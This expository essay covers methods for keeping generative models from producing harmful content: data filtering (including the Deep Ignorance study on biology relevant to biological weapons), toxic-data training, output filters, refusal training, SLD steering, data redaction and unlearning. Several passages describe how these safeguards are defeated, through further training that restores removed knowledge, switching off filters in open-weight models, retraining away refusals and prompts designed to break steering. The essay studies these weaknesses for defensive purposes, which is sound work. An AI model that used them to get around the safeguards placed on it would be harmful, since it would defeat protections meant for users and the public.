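Stability AI filtered much more strictly for Stable Diffusion 2, in late 2022. It used a LAION classifier that scores how likely a picture is to be unsafe, and removed pictures scoring above 0.1, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*. This meant removing even pictures that the classifier rated 85% likely to be safe. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset",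 and that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. For version 2.1, the company raised the threshold to 0.98 and continued training. It trained the base version for another 220,000 steps on top of 1.4 million, so correcting the false alarms did not require starting again.

There was a good reason to filter out adult content. According to The Decoder, Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, told critics that none of them could explain why anyone should publish a model that included both sexual content and images of children. Removing the pornography makes the two harder to combine, and it doesn't require finding any abuse images. Mostaque also told users that they could train sexual content back into the model. That was true, so filtering the training data of an open-weight model protects people only from users who don't add the content back.

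### Mickey Mouse without the cartoons

Bogen and colleagues suggest treating CommonCanvas as a "gold-standard" model with the copyrighted pictures left out. It still learned to draw Mickey Mouse from people's own photographs. An unlearning method that matched such a model perfectly would also produce one that draws Mickey Mouse, because the choice of what to delete missed those photographs.

Deleting more data can also remove harmless material. Bogen and colleagues write that, to be sure of removing Spiderman, a developer might delete everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form. Nudity raises a similar problem, since paintings, medical diagrams and swimwear pictures all show much of the body. Such images could be why the early DALL-E 3 still produced nudity, although the filters may also have missed some explicit pictures.

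### Keeping a model ignorant of dangerous biology

Filtering has worked best against specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model trained on almost nothing about biology relevant to biological weapons stays ignorant of the subject when somebody later tries to teach it. They measured the model's knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless facts.

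Their filter began with a keyword rule. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject and checked each for relevance, leaving 6,178. The rule flagged any document containing at least two of these terms. It caught 98% of the relevant papers in a test collection, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The share of false alarms must be much higher on the open web, because relevant documents are far rarer there and the list included terms as general as "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses". The rule flagged 8.42% of 410 million web documents, or about 35 million. Adding a classifier to check the flagged documents, with a threshold of 0.5, reduced the share removed to 0.94% of all the web documents.

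They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens with more science and instructions. One model trained on unfiltered data. The "strong" filter removed everything the keyword rule flagged. The "weak" filter did the same for the web text, but in the last 50 billion tokens it removed only flagged documents that the classifier also rejected. They repeated a little of the remaining text in the filtered data so that every model trained on the same amount.

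A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology, by always picking the longest answer. Guessing scores 25% on every test in the table. The researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder format that scores each answer separately, so that the model cannot compare the options.

| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
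|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

In the harder format, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above guessing, so there was little knowledge for filtering to keep out. Filtering hardly reduced the models' general knowledge.

The researchers next tried to undo the protection by training the models further on 24,453 papers of the kind the filter was built to remove, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which edits a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but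 it did not change the filtered models' biology scores. This is good evidence that suppressing knowledge already in a model's weights is much more fragile than keeping it out from the start.

Filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no model withstood further training combined with such a passage. The training attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and a determined attacker could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training documents would be harder to get than computing time, and note that WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. O'Brien's team used small models and multiple-choice questions, which is far from testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

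### Adding toxic text on purpose

Filtering toxic language has had more mixed results. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found that filtering made a language model less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text. They trained models of the Olmo-1B design, with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web text, combined with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. The mixtures ranged from 20 to 26 billion tokens, and they trained on each one twice.

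Their reasoning concerns how networks store concepts. A network seems to represent many concepts as directions in the space of its internal values. When there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. For a concept i with direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1, Li and colleagues define

entanglement of i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

A value of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it coincides with one of them or points exactly opposite. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for disagreement, for example, then pushing the model away from toxicity also makes it worse at disagreeing. In a toy network with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. For the language models, they used a less direct test, training simple classifiers to recognise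 toxic text from the models' internal values. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model trained with 25% 4chan data than for the clean one.

Li and colleagues then tried to make the models less toxic. One method was steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from the toxic direction while it writes. Another was DPO, which trains the model further on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. It also gives the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower numbers are better for both toxicity and loss.

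| Training data | Control | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
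| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan data was initially more toxic than the clean model, but less toxic after weak steering or DPO, at almost the same loss. The advantage is less clear under heavier steering. At similar losses, the 4chan model with medium steering scored much better on ToxiGen than the clean model with strong steering, but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. Steering worked best with about 10% 4chan data. With more, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the clean one. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to break their controls. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, a difference that could be due to chance.

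These gains depend on someone applying the steering. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the steering out, and would then have a more toxic model than if the developer had trained on clean data.

### Facts and manners

One of these experiments supports removing bad data and the other supports adding it, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because they concern different things. Which mutations let a virus spread through the air is a precise fact that appears in few documents, and a model that has not read them cannot easily work it out. Toxicity is a tendency that needs no precise knowledge, and a model can still pick up hostility and insults from novels, news reports and arguments about football after the worst forums are removed.

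O'Brien and colleagues offer this as speculation, but they have some evidence for it. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text, and found that these did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered models. The two experiments also had different aims. Li and colleagues measured how well a developer can suppress a behaviour, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how well an attacker can restore knowledge. Li and colleagues did not train their steered models on more abusive text afterwards, so their results do not show that toxic data makes a model safer against someone who wants it to be toxic. A sensible developer would filter out rare and dangerous facts, but test whether the same approach works for abusive language before relying on it.

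### The price of starting again

One full training run in *Deep Ignorance* took 15,632 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip), or about five days on 128 chips. The most thorough version of the filter added 0.83% to the computation. The researchers' attempt to undo the filtering took about 34 GPU-hours. Editing a model's weights usually means further training of a similar kind, so at this scale an edit of that length would take roughly 1/460 as much computation as retraining. Larger models take far more computation to retrain. According to its model card on Hugging Face, the first version of Stable Diffusion took about 200,000 GPU-hours on an older chip, or more than a month on 256 of them.

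Kong and Chaudhuri point out that other problems can become apparent after training, and that fixing them may take several retrainings. If ten faults were found one after another, retraining the *Deep Ignorance* model each time would take about 156,000 GPU-hours in total, compared with about 340 for editing it.

The amount of computation needed to clean the data therefore depends mostly on when the developer learns of the problem. Before the first training run, filtering can add less than 1% to the computation. After release, the same filter requires a whole new run, and if the weights are open, it doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded. Developers can easily anticipate problems with pornography and pathogens, but few would think to check what their model draws for "japanese body" until someone had typed it into the finished product.

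## Filters, refusals and steering, and the argument for changing the weights

A developer who finds a fault after release can often deal with it without retraining the model from scratch. A filter can block a prompt or a finished image, and steering can push an image away from unwanted content as the model generates it. Refusal training takes longer, but far less time than full retraining. Unlearning is worth the effort only if it does something that these controls do not.

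### Filters and false alarms

A prompt filter checks a request before the model generates anything. The simplest kind looks for banned words and would probably have missed nearly all of the I2P prompts. Most others are classifiers. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of how safety systems for image generators treat different dialects, tested three. NSFW-T is a small language model that flags any prompt with a toxicity score above 0.5. LatentGuard turns the prompt into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to the lists for a fixed set of harmful concepts. OpenAI's Moderation API gives a separate score for each category of harm.

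An output filter does the same job on the finished picture. Both kinds of classifier learn from a fixed set of examples, so they cope badly with types of harm missing from that set, as *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) points out. Some newer filters avoid this by using a general-purpose model to check the picture against a written policy. The developer can then change the policy without training a new filter, but has to word it very carefully.

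Filters add delay and make a product more complicated. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, warns that they also often wrongly flag material about marginalised groups and text in languages other than English, such as German. Accuracy varies widely between filters. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three image filters with human labels on 400 generated pictures. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker matched the human labels for 59.0% of the pictures, a research classifier called Unsafe Diffusion for 73.5%, and the Moderation API for 89.2%.

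A single agreement figure doesn't show how many mistakes are misses and how many are false alarms. Suppose a service produces 10 million images a day, of which 0.5% are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful images and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Shown to users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 47,500 | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| Acceptable | 199,000 | 9,751,000 | 9,950,000 |

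The filter classifies nearly 98% of all images correctly, yet four out of five images it blocks are acceptable. Acceptable images outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces many mistakes. If half of all images were harmful, 98% of the images blocked by the same filter would be harmful.

Adding a second filter of the same quality would let fewer harmful images through but block more acceptable ones. If their errors were independent, 125 harmful images would get past both filters, and the two together would block about 394,000 acceptable ones. In practice more than 125 would get through, because two filters tend to miss the same unusual images.

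Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off its filters, as the Lexica website seems to have done with Stable Diffusion, whereas only the operator of a hosted service can switch off that service's filters. A filter also needs information about the material it is meant to block. Bogen and colleagues cite a Facebook scheme against the spread of intimate pictures, which asked people to upload the pictures so that the company could recognise them.

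### Teaching a model to refuse

Refusal training starts with prompts that the developer wants the model to decline. In the simplest version, the developer pairs each prompt with a refusal and trains the model to predict it, in the same way that the model learned to predict web text. Another version uses DPO, with the refusal as the better answer and the harmful reply as the worse one. Write p for the probability that the model now gives to an answer and p₀ for its probability before this training. DPO computes

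margin = log [p(refusal) / p₀(refusal)] − log [p(harmful reply) / p₀(harmful reply)]

and adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = log (1 + e^(−β · margin))

where β sets how strongly the training reacts to the margin. At the start both ratios are 1, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful reply, the margin is log 4, and with β = 1 the loss falls to log 1.25, or 0.22. The loss would be just as low if the refusal became four times as likely and the harmful reply stayed as likely as before. So DPO trains the model to prefer the refusal, and it can succeed without the model losing any knowledge.

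Refusal training requires a training run and a good set of prompts, and it doesn't slow the model down afterwards. The model's response can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes this as the main difference from unlearning, which aims to remove an ability in every context. A model with refusal training might explain a poison to a toxicology student but refuse someone who says they plan to use it. However, it has to rely on what users say about themselves.

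Users of a hosted model cannot switch the refusals off, though they can try to word a request so that the model complies. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training. Refusal training also suits language models better than image generators, because a diffusion model produces images and cannot refuse in words. The nearest equivalent is to train it to generate a harmless image instead.

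### Steering a picture as it forms

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the arithmetic that turns the model's predictions into a picture. Schramowski and colleagues built their method, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), on the guidance technique of Ho and Salimans, which uses two predictions of the noise at each step, ε(z) with no prompt and ε(z, p) with the user's prompt p. SLD adds a third, ε(z, S), for a fixed text S that lists unwanted things such as "hate", "nudity", "blood" and "weapons". The program then uses

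safe noise = ε(z) + g · [ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ]

where g is the guidance strength (1 + w in the earlier formula) and γ is the safety correction. If γ is 0, this is ordinary guidance. Otherwise

γ = μ · [ε(z, S) − ε(z)]

The bracket isolates what the unwanted text would add to the picture. The factor μ sets how much of it to subtract, separately for each number in z:

μ = min(1, s · |ε(z, p) − ε(z, S)|) if ε(z, p) − ε(z, S) < λ, and otherwise 0

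Here s is the strength of the steering and λ is a threshold. (The published equation has max in place of min, but Schramowski and colleagues describe a cap at 1, which requires min.)

In the earlier example, the network predicts 0.4 for one value without the prompt and 0.6 with it. With g = 3, ordinary guidance gives 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.0. Now let the unwanted text give 0.7, with s = 1,000 and λ = 0.01. The difference 0.6 − 0.7 is below λ, and multiplying its size by 1,000 takes μ to its cap of 1. The correction is then 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and the program uses 0.4 + 3 × (0.2 − 0.3) = 0.1. If the unwanted text had given 0.3, the difference would have been above λ and the value would have stayed at 1.0.

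This test is crude because it depends only on which prediction is larger and by how much. If the prompt lowered the value from 0.4 to 0.2 and the unwanted text lowered it from 0.4 to 0.1, the program would make no correction, even though both changes are in the same direction.

Two refinements limit the damage to the rest of the picture. The program usually makes no corrections in the first few of about 50 steps, so that the composition can form. It also adds part of a running average of past corrections to each new one, so that repeated corrections in the same direction grow stronger. Schramowski and colleagues tested four settings on the I2P prompts. The last column of the table gives FID, which measures how much the generated pictures as a group differ from real photographs; lower is better.

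| Setting | Steps left alone | s | λ | Judged inappropriate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | – | 39% | 14.4 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.3 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 9% | 18.8 |

The judge's false-positive rate was itself about 9%, so the maximum setting may have removed nearly everything inappropriate. It also changed the pictures most. For a prompt that would otherwise produce a nude, the medium setting tended to put the person in a bikini, and the strong setting in something more like a dress.

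Schramowski and colleagues report a user study in which 64% of judgements rated the picture steered at the maximum setting as good as the original or better, and 36% rated it worse. They conclude that people slightly prefer the steered pictures, but the 64% includes ties, so it does not establish a preference. The third prediction also increases the computation for each picture by roughly half.

Anyone who runs the program can leave the correction out. SLD also works only because the model has learned what nudity and violence look like, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all such pictures from the training data. If unlearning erased a concept completely, there would be no need to steer away from it, but if it erased the concept only partly, SLD might no longer work on what was left.

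### Kong and Chaudhuri's argument

Filters and steering share a weakness, which is that they work only if the person running the model chooses to use them. Kong and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data Redaction from Conditional Generative Models*, make this the centre of their case for data redaction. They distinguish redaction from machine unlearning, by which they mean removing the influence of training examples, though it counts as unlearning in the wider sense that is now common. Their argument runs as follows:

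1. Some prompts will very probably lead a trained model to produce undesirable content.
2. Removing the undesirable examples and retraining is too expensive for a large modern model.
3. Filters and steering leave the weights unchanged. If the owner shares the weights, other people decide whether to use these controls.
4. So the owner should change the weights themselves, to prevent undesirable outputs more efficiently and reliably.

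Their own experiments support the claim that editing a model takes less computation than training one. Editing a model that draws birds from descriptions took about half an hour on one chip, while training it had taken more than a day. Editing a speech model took less than four hours on one chip, while training it had taken two to three days on eight, so the edit needed about a hundredth of the chip time. These models are small, but the estimated saving for *Deep Ignorance* was even larger.

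The third premise is true, but it supports the argument less than it seems to, because someone who can delete a filter can also retrain the weights. Kong and Chaudhuri believe that nothing can stop a person who has unwanted examples from training the model on them, but they reply that an edit still makes misuse harder. Deleting a filter takes a moment, while training a celebrity's voice back into a speech model requires enough recordings of it. An edit therefore gives less protection against material that is easy to find, such as pornography, than against material that may be scarce, such as recordings of a private person's voice.

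The argument also doesn't cover most accidental harm. Kong and Chaudhuri edit how the model responds to a chosen set of prompts, and note that a harmless prompt, such as "a day in the park", might very occasionally still produce a violent picture. An output filter could catch that picture regardless of the prompt.

### Hosted models

When a company keeps the weights on its own computers, its users cannot remove the filter, so the third premise does not apply. Kong and Chaudhuri write in a footnote that they believe filtering is the only possible solution for a closed-source model. This is true for a business that builds an app on someone else's model and has no access to the weights, but the model's owner does have access and must decide whether editing them adds enough to what the filter already does.

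If an edit reduced the harmful share from 0.5% to 0.1% in the example of 10 million images a day, the model would produce 10,000 harmful images a day. The same filter would let through 500 of them instead of 2,500, but would still block about 200,000 acceptable images. The company could instead relax the filter until it caught only 75% of harmful images and wrongly blocked 0.5% of acceptable ones. Users would then see 2,500 harmful images a day, as they did before the edit, but the filter would block only about 50,000 acceptable ones. This assumes that the filter works as well on the harmful images that remain, which may be the hardest to recognise.

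Editing the weights also has drawbacks. A company can change a filter quickly and set it differently for a children's app and a medical one, whereas an edit to the weights applies to everyone who uses them. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) also warn that the performance losses from several safety techniques can add up when they are combined.

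In *On the Limitations and Prospects of Machine Unlearning for Generative AI*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave another reason to prefer unlearning: people can often get around filters. But people can get around edited weights too. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested weight editing and steering on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using four sets of prompts designed to produce nudity. Without a safeguard, between 33% and 74% of the pictures showed full nudity, depending on the set. The range was 0% to 66% with four methods that edit the weights, 6% to 46% with SLD at its maximum setting, and 1% to 15% with their own new steering method.

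The 0% is less impressive than it looks, because the edit that achieved it left 46% of the pictures on that set without the subject the prompt had asked for, such as a recognisable person. Kil and colleagues found that the usual yes-or-no classifiers often mark such ruined pictures as safe, so they used a model that sorts pictures into four groups, including one for irrelevant results. It agreed with human judges 83% of the time. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an old model, but they also tested the later Stable Diffusion 3 on some of the worst I2P prompts. Without a safeguard, 41% of the pictures were relevant and not fully unsafe. Two weight edits raised this to 49% and 51%, and their own steering method raised it to 65%.

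These results give the operator of a hosted service no general reason to prefer editing the weights to steering. The edits differed so much from one another that the choice of method matters more than whether it changes the weights.

### Open-weight models

The argument for changing the weights is much stronger for open-weight models. As Bogen and colleagues point out, such a model cannot include a filter, so every developer who builds on it has to add one. Changes to the weights, including refusal training, are the only protection present in each downloaded copy. They help anyone who downloads the model and uses it unmodified, probably including many people who would never think to install a filter.

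Changes to the weights help less against determined misuse, because one person can train the content back in and post the result online for everyone else to download. Protection can also weaken without anyone intending it. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how training data affects unsafe pictures, found that further training on only safe pictures raised the rate of unsafe output in every condition tested. The models in that study had started from different mixtures of training data and had not undergone unlearning, so edited models might behave differently. Still, people routinely adapt open-weight models, and a developer cannot assume that an edit will survive further training.

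### Five mismatches between aims and methods

Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning can do much of what people ask of it. They describe five mismatches between its aims and its methods, some of which matter much more than others for harmful outputs.

*Suppressing an output does not remove the training data.* The information may still be in the weights and affect other outputs, so suppression would probably not satisfy a law requiring a company to remove someone's data. The best defense of suppression is that it is usually what a developer worried about harmful outputs wants. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, calls suppression the practical choice because complete removal is hard to guarantee and may damage the model. This argument is good for a hosted chatbot but weaker for open weights, which other people can examine and retrain.

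*Removing the training data does not reliably suppress the output.* CommonCanvas drew Mickey Mouse without being trained on the cartoons, and *No Safe Dose* gives stronger evidence. Image generators trained on collections in which a safety filter had found no unsafe pictures still produced unsafe images 13% to 23% of the time. The filter may have missed some, but keeping only pictures that all four of the study's judges called safe, which discarded another 14.7% of the collection, lowered the unsafe rate only from 16.6% to 13.6%.

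Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, reply that this mismatch confuses two tasks. Suppose that a developer has a forget set F containing some examples of a behaviour, and that the training data D contains a larger set F* of all its examples. They define the tasks by the model that each should match:

untraining: a model trained on D without F

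unlearning: a model trained on D without F*

A few toxic posts can then stand for toxic language in general, and the method has to generalise from them, so deleting only those posts is not enough. But Triantafillou and colleagues admit that a developer may be unable to specify F*, and the results in *No Safe Dose* suggest that even a model trained without F* might keep the behaviour. If the danger comes from combining harmless facts, F* may be empty. These problems support Feng and colleagues' advice to judge unlearning by the model's outputs.

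A model's outputs depend on what the user types as well as on the model itself. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one person's records but with those of many similar people. A user supplies the person's address and other details, and the model correctly infers an illness. Similarly, someone could paste a dangerous passage into a prompt and ask for an explanation. Suppression can sometimes prevent this better than removal, since circuit breaking stopped the models in *Deep Ignorance* from using such passages and cleaning the training data did not. A prompt filter could also catch some of these passages.

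*Harmless outputs can be put to harmful use.* A chemist who already has most of a recipe for a poison may need only one ordinary fact about a reaction. No filter, refusal or change to the model can withhold that fact without also stopping the model from teaching chemistry. This objection is weaker when the output is itself harmful. A sexualized picture of a child, for example, is harmful however anyone uses it. Many of the Grok pictures fall between these cases, because the lack of consent made them abusive.

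Unlearning one set of facts may change a model's answers about others that seem unrelated. Zhou and colleagues note that unlearning Van Gogh's style may also affect Monet's. Changing the weights can therefore alter outputs that nobody thought to test. Filters have side effects too, such as the 199,000 wrongly blocked images, but a company can count the blocked images, review a sample, and switch the filter off if it blocks too many.

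Bogen and colleagues conclude that policymakers should not expect a model that can do "everything but X", any more than they should expect a computer that can run every program except harmful ones. They still think unlearning can be useful alongside other controls, and that a reasonable effort may sometimes satisfy the law. The mismatches they describe are a good reason not to rely on unlearning alone, but a weaker reason not to use it to make a particular kind of picture rarer, which is all that many developers need.

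### Is unlearning just refusal training?

Much of the disagreement here is about what "unlearning" means. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to keep the term for methods that aim to match a model retrained without a specified set of data. They would call most work on harmful outputs suppression, alignment or something else. Triantafillou and colleagues, in a paper published within months of *Position*, call that kind of data deletion "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour.

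Unlearning and refusal training overlap a good deal in their methods. Negative preference optimisation, a common unlearning method for language models, uses essentially the formula for direct preference optimisation (DPO) without the refusal term. Its loss therefore falls only if the harmful reply becomes less likely, whereas the DPO loss can also fall if the refusal becomes more likely. Neither formula requires the model to lose the underlying knowledge.

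*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared unlearning methods with refusal-style training by using each to suppress chosen facts in language models, then training all the models further. The refusal-trained models had stopped giving the facts sooner, but they recovered nearly all of them within a few steps of further training. The unlearned models also recovered some, but consistently fewer. Because the experiment concerned particular facts in language models, its results may not apply to pornography in an image generator.

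Unlearning may change a model more deeply than refusal training does, but it usually doesn't remove the content completely. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined models' internal representations after unlearning and found that most of the approximate methods it covered left the supposedly forgotten information in the middle layers, in a form the researchers could restore, even when tests of the outputs indicated success. The two approaches therefore differ more in degree than in kind. For a hosted model, refusal training may be the better choice when the answer should depend on who is asking. For an open-weight model, the main consideration is how much work it takes to restore the content, which a developer can learn only by trying to restore it.

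## Defining what the model should no longer produce

An unlearning algorithm needs examples of unwanted outputs, or a test it can apply to any output, and people don't always agree on either. Kil and colleagues had 20 people sort 400 generated pictures into the four groups that their automatic judge uses. The judge agreed with the people on 93% of pictures in the sexual category, but only 79% for hate and 70% for harassment. These figures are rough because each category had only about 40 pictures, but it makes sense that a naked body is easier to recognise than an insult. A developer who used such a judge's labels to unlearn harassment would be training on many labels that people reject.

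### A list, a check or a score

Kong and Chaudhuri write Ω for the set of unwanted outputs and give three ways to specify it.

The simplest definition is a list of samples. A developer can use one whenever somebody has already labelled examples, such as pictures that users have reported. The list does not specify which other pictures are unwanted, so the algorithm has to generalise from the examples.

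A validity check is a function v(x) that returns 1 if an output is acceptable and 0 if it is not. For a model that writes code, the check could be a compiler, which rejects any program with a syntax error. To catch stray white pixels in generated digits, Kong and Chaudhuri added up the brightness along the edge of each image and rejected images whose total was above a limit. A check works on previously unseen outputs, but it doesn't indicate how close a rejected output came to passing.

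A scoring classifier gives each output x a score f(x) between 0 and 1, with higher scores for outputs that are more likely to be acceptable. The developer picks a threshold τ, and Ω is the set of outputs with f(x) < τ. The developer needs full access to the classifier because training requires calculating how a small change to the output would change the score. A commercial service that returns only a score, such as Perspective, can therefore be used as a validity check but not as a scoring classifier.

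### Training a GAN to avoid the target

All three procedures continue the training of a finished GAN, in which the generator tries to fool the discriminator, but they change what counts as fake:

p_fake = λ · p_G + (1 − λ) · p_Ω

Here p_G is the distribution of the generator's own pictures and p_Ω is a distribution over the unwanted ones. With λ = 0.8, a fifth of the "fakes" are unwanted pictures, even if they are genuine photographs. The "real" examples come only from the acceptable part of the training data. The discriminator D then maximises, and the generator minimises,

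average over real x of [α₊ log D(x) + (1 − α₊) log(1 − D(x))] + average over fake x of [α₋ log D(x) + (1 − α₋) log(1 − D(x))]

where α₊ and α₋ are the scores that the discriminator should aim for, such as 0.9 for real pictures and 0.1 for fakes. Using these instead of 1 and 0 makes the discriminator more robust.

If the unwanted pictures are given as a list, p_Ω is a random draw from that list. If they are defined by a validity check, the program builds the list during training. It starts with any training pictures that fail the check. In each round, it draws T pictures from the current generator, adds those that fail to the list, and trains the generator again. This concentrates the training on mistakes the model actually makes.

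With a scoring classifier, the program also replaces the discriminator's score with a guided one:

guided score = D(x) if f(x) ≥ τ, and otherwise α₋ + (D(x) − α₋) · f(x)

Suppose the discriminator scores a convincing but unwanted picture at 0.7 and the classifier scores it at 0.2, with τ = 0.5 and α₋ = 0.1. The guided score is then 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22, so the generator is rewarded little for such pictures.

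Kong and Chaudhuri prove that the ideal result of this training is exact redaction, with zero probability on Ω. Their theorem assumes that p_Ω covers all of Ω and nothing else, that Ω has a finite, non-zero volume, that α₊ is above ½ and α₋ below it, and that training finds the best generator against the best discriminator. With the values above and λ = 0.8, the ideal discriminator would score acceptable pictures at 0.98/1.8, or about 0.54, and unwanted ones at 0.1.

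Real training does not meet these conditions. A list of aeroplane photographs is a set of separate points with no volume, and no training run finds the exact optimum. The theorem also doesn't explain why redaction would work better than deletion, because an ideal GAN, unlike a bell curve, would reach the same distribution if trained only on the acceptable pictures. The practical advantage probably comes from giving the discriminator real examples of what to reject, since after deletion its only such examples are the generator's outputs.

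In the main experiment, each algorithm had to stop a small GAN from producing one class of picture. The original training had taken 200 passes through the data. The table gives the share of generated pictures that still belonged to the unwanted class.

| Unwanted class | Extra passes | Before | List | Validity check | Scoring classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten zeros | 8 | 11% | 0.008% | 0.006% | 0.005% |
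| Aeroplanes, 32 × 32 pixels | 30 | 13% | 0.75% | 0.76% | 1.16% |
| Aeroplanes, 96 × 96 pixels | 40 | 6.2% | 0.09% | 0.08% | 0.12% |

The three descriptions worked about equally well, so a plain list of examples is enough when they represent the unwanted class well. A smaller λ reduced the number of unwanted pictures but also lowered the quality of the others.

Redaction also worked better than deletion. A model retrained without frogs and similar pictures still produced frogs 5.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% after redaction. The redacted models' other pictures were closer to real ones, with an FID of 28 to 37 depending on the class, compared with 39 to 49 after deletion. At a medium threshold, redaction lowered the share of ambiguous handwritten digits from 2.07% to 1.70%, while deletion and retraining resulted in 2.17%.

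The same classifier defined the target and counted the failures, which weakens these figures. A generator trained against a classifier can learn to fool it, and Kong and Chaudhuri suggest using a variant of their third algorithm to create pictures that fool a classifier. A second classifier, or a few people looking at samples, would have made the results more convincing. The method also applies only to models that take no prompt.

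### Letting users mark what they don't want

Kong and Chaudhuri's procedures need the original training data, which someone who has only downloaded a model may not have. *Adapt then Unlearn* (Tiwary, Guha and colleagues, 2023) replaces the data with feedback from a user, who marks the GAN's pictures that have an unwanted feature. The method then proceeds in two stages.

1. Train copies of the generator on the marked pictures until they produce only the unwanted kind. Because there may be only a few dozen such pictures, a penalty discourages changes to the weights that matter most for the model's general ability.
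2. Return to the original generator and train it on the unmarked pictures, with an added penalty for having weights close to those of the copies.

If θ is the list of weights being trained and θ_N the weights of a copy, the penalty that worked best was

repulsion = exp(−a · ‖θ − θ_N‖²)

where ‖θ − θ_N‖ is the distance between the two lists and a is a positive constant. The penalty is largest when the weights coincide and fades as they move apart, so it stops mattering once the generator is far enough away. The unmarked pictures keep the quality up in the meantime. Simply moving the weights away from θ_N, without this training, also removed the unwanted feature but damaged the pictures. When the target was a fringe, it also removed feminine features, because the two go together in the data.

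Tiwary and colleagues tested the method on StyleGAN2, a much better image generator than Kong and Chaudhuri's. They used a classifier in place of a user to sort 1,000 generated pictures. On photographs of celebrities, the method removed 90% of fringes, 94% of hats, 94% of bald heads and 94% of glasses, compared with 84%, 99%, 72% and 59% for retraining from scratch without the unwanted photographs. Picture quality fell somewhat, with FID rising from 5.3 to between 9.5 and 11.2. On animal faces, the method removed 96% of cats but 79% of dogs. Without the repulsion penalty, it removed about ten percentage points less in the two cases tested, fringes and hats.

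On the older kind of GAN, the method was 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points better than Kong and Chaudhuri's at removing handwritten digits. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test toxic content, because they lacked labelled data. Hatred is also harder to identify in a picture than a hat or glasses. If a user marks ten pictures of women with fringes, the marks alone don't establish whether the problem is the fringe, the women or the style of photograph, so the user has to choose unmarked pictures that rule out the wrong interpretations.

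### Content that depends on context

An algorithm can apply a distinction only if that distinction shows up in the prompt or the output, and many of the distinctions people care about are hard to see in either.

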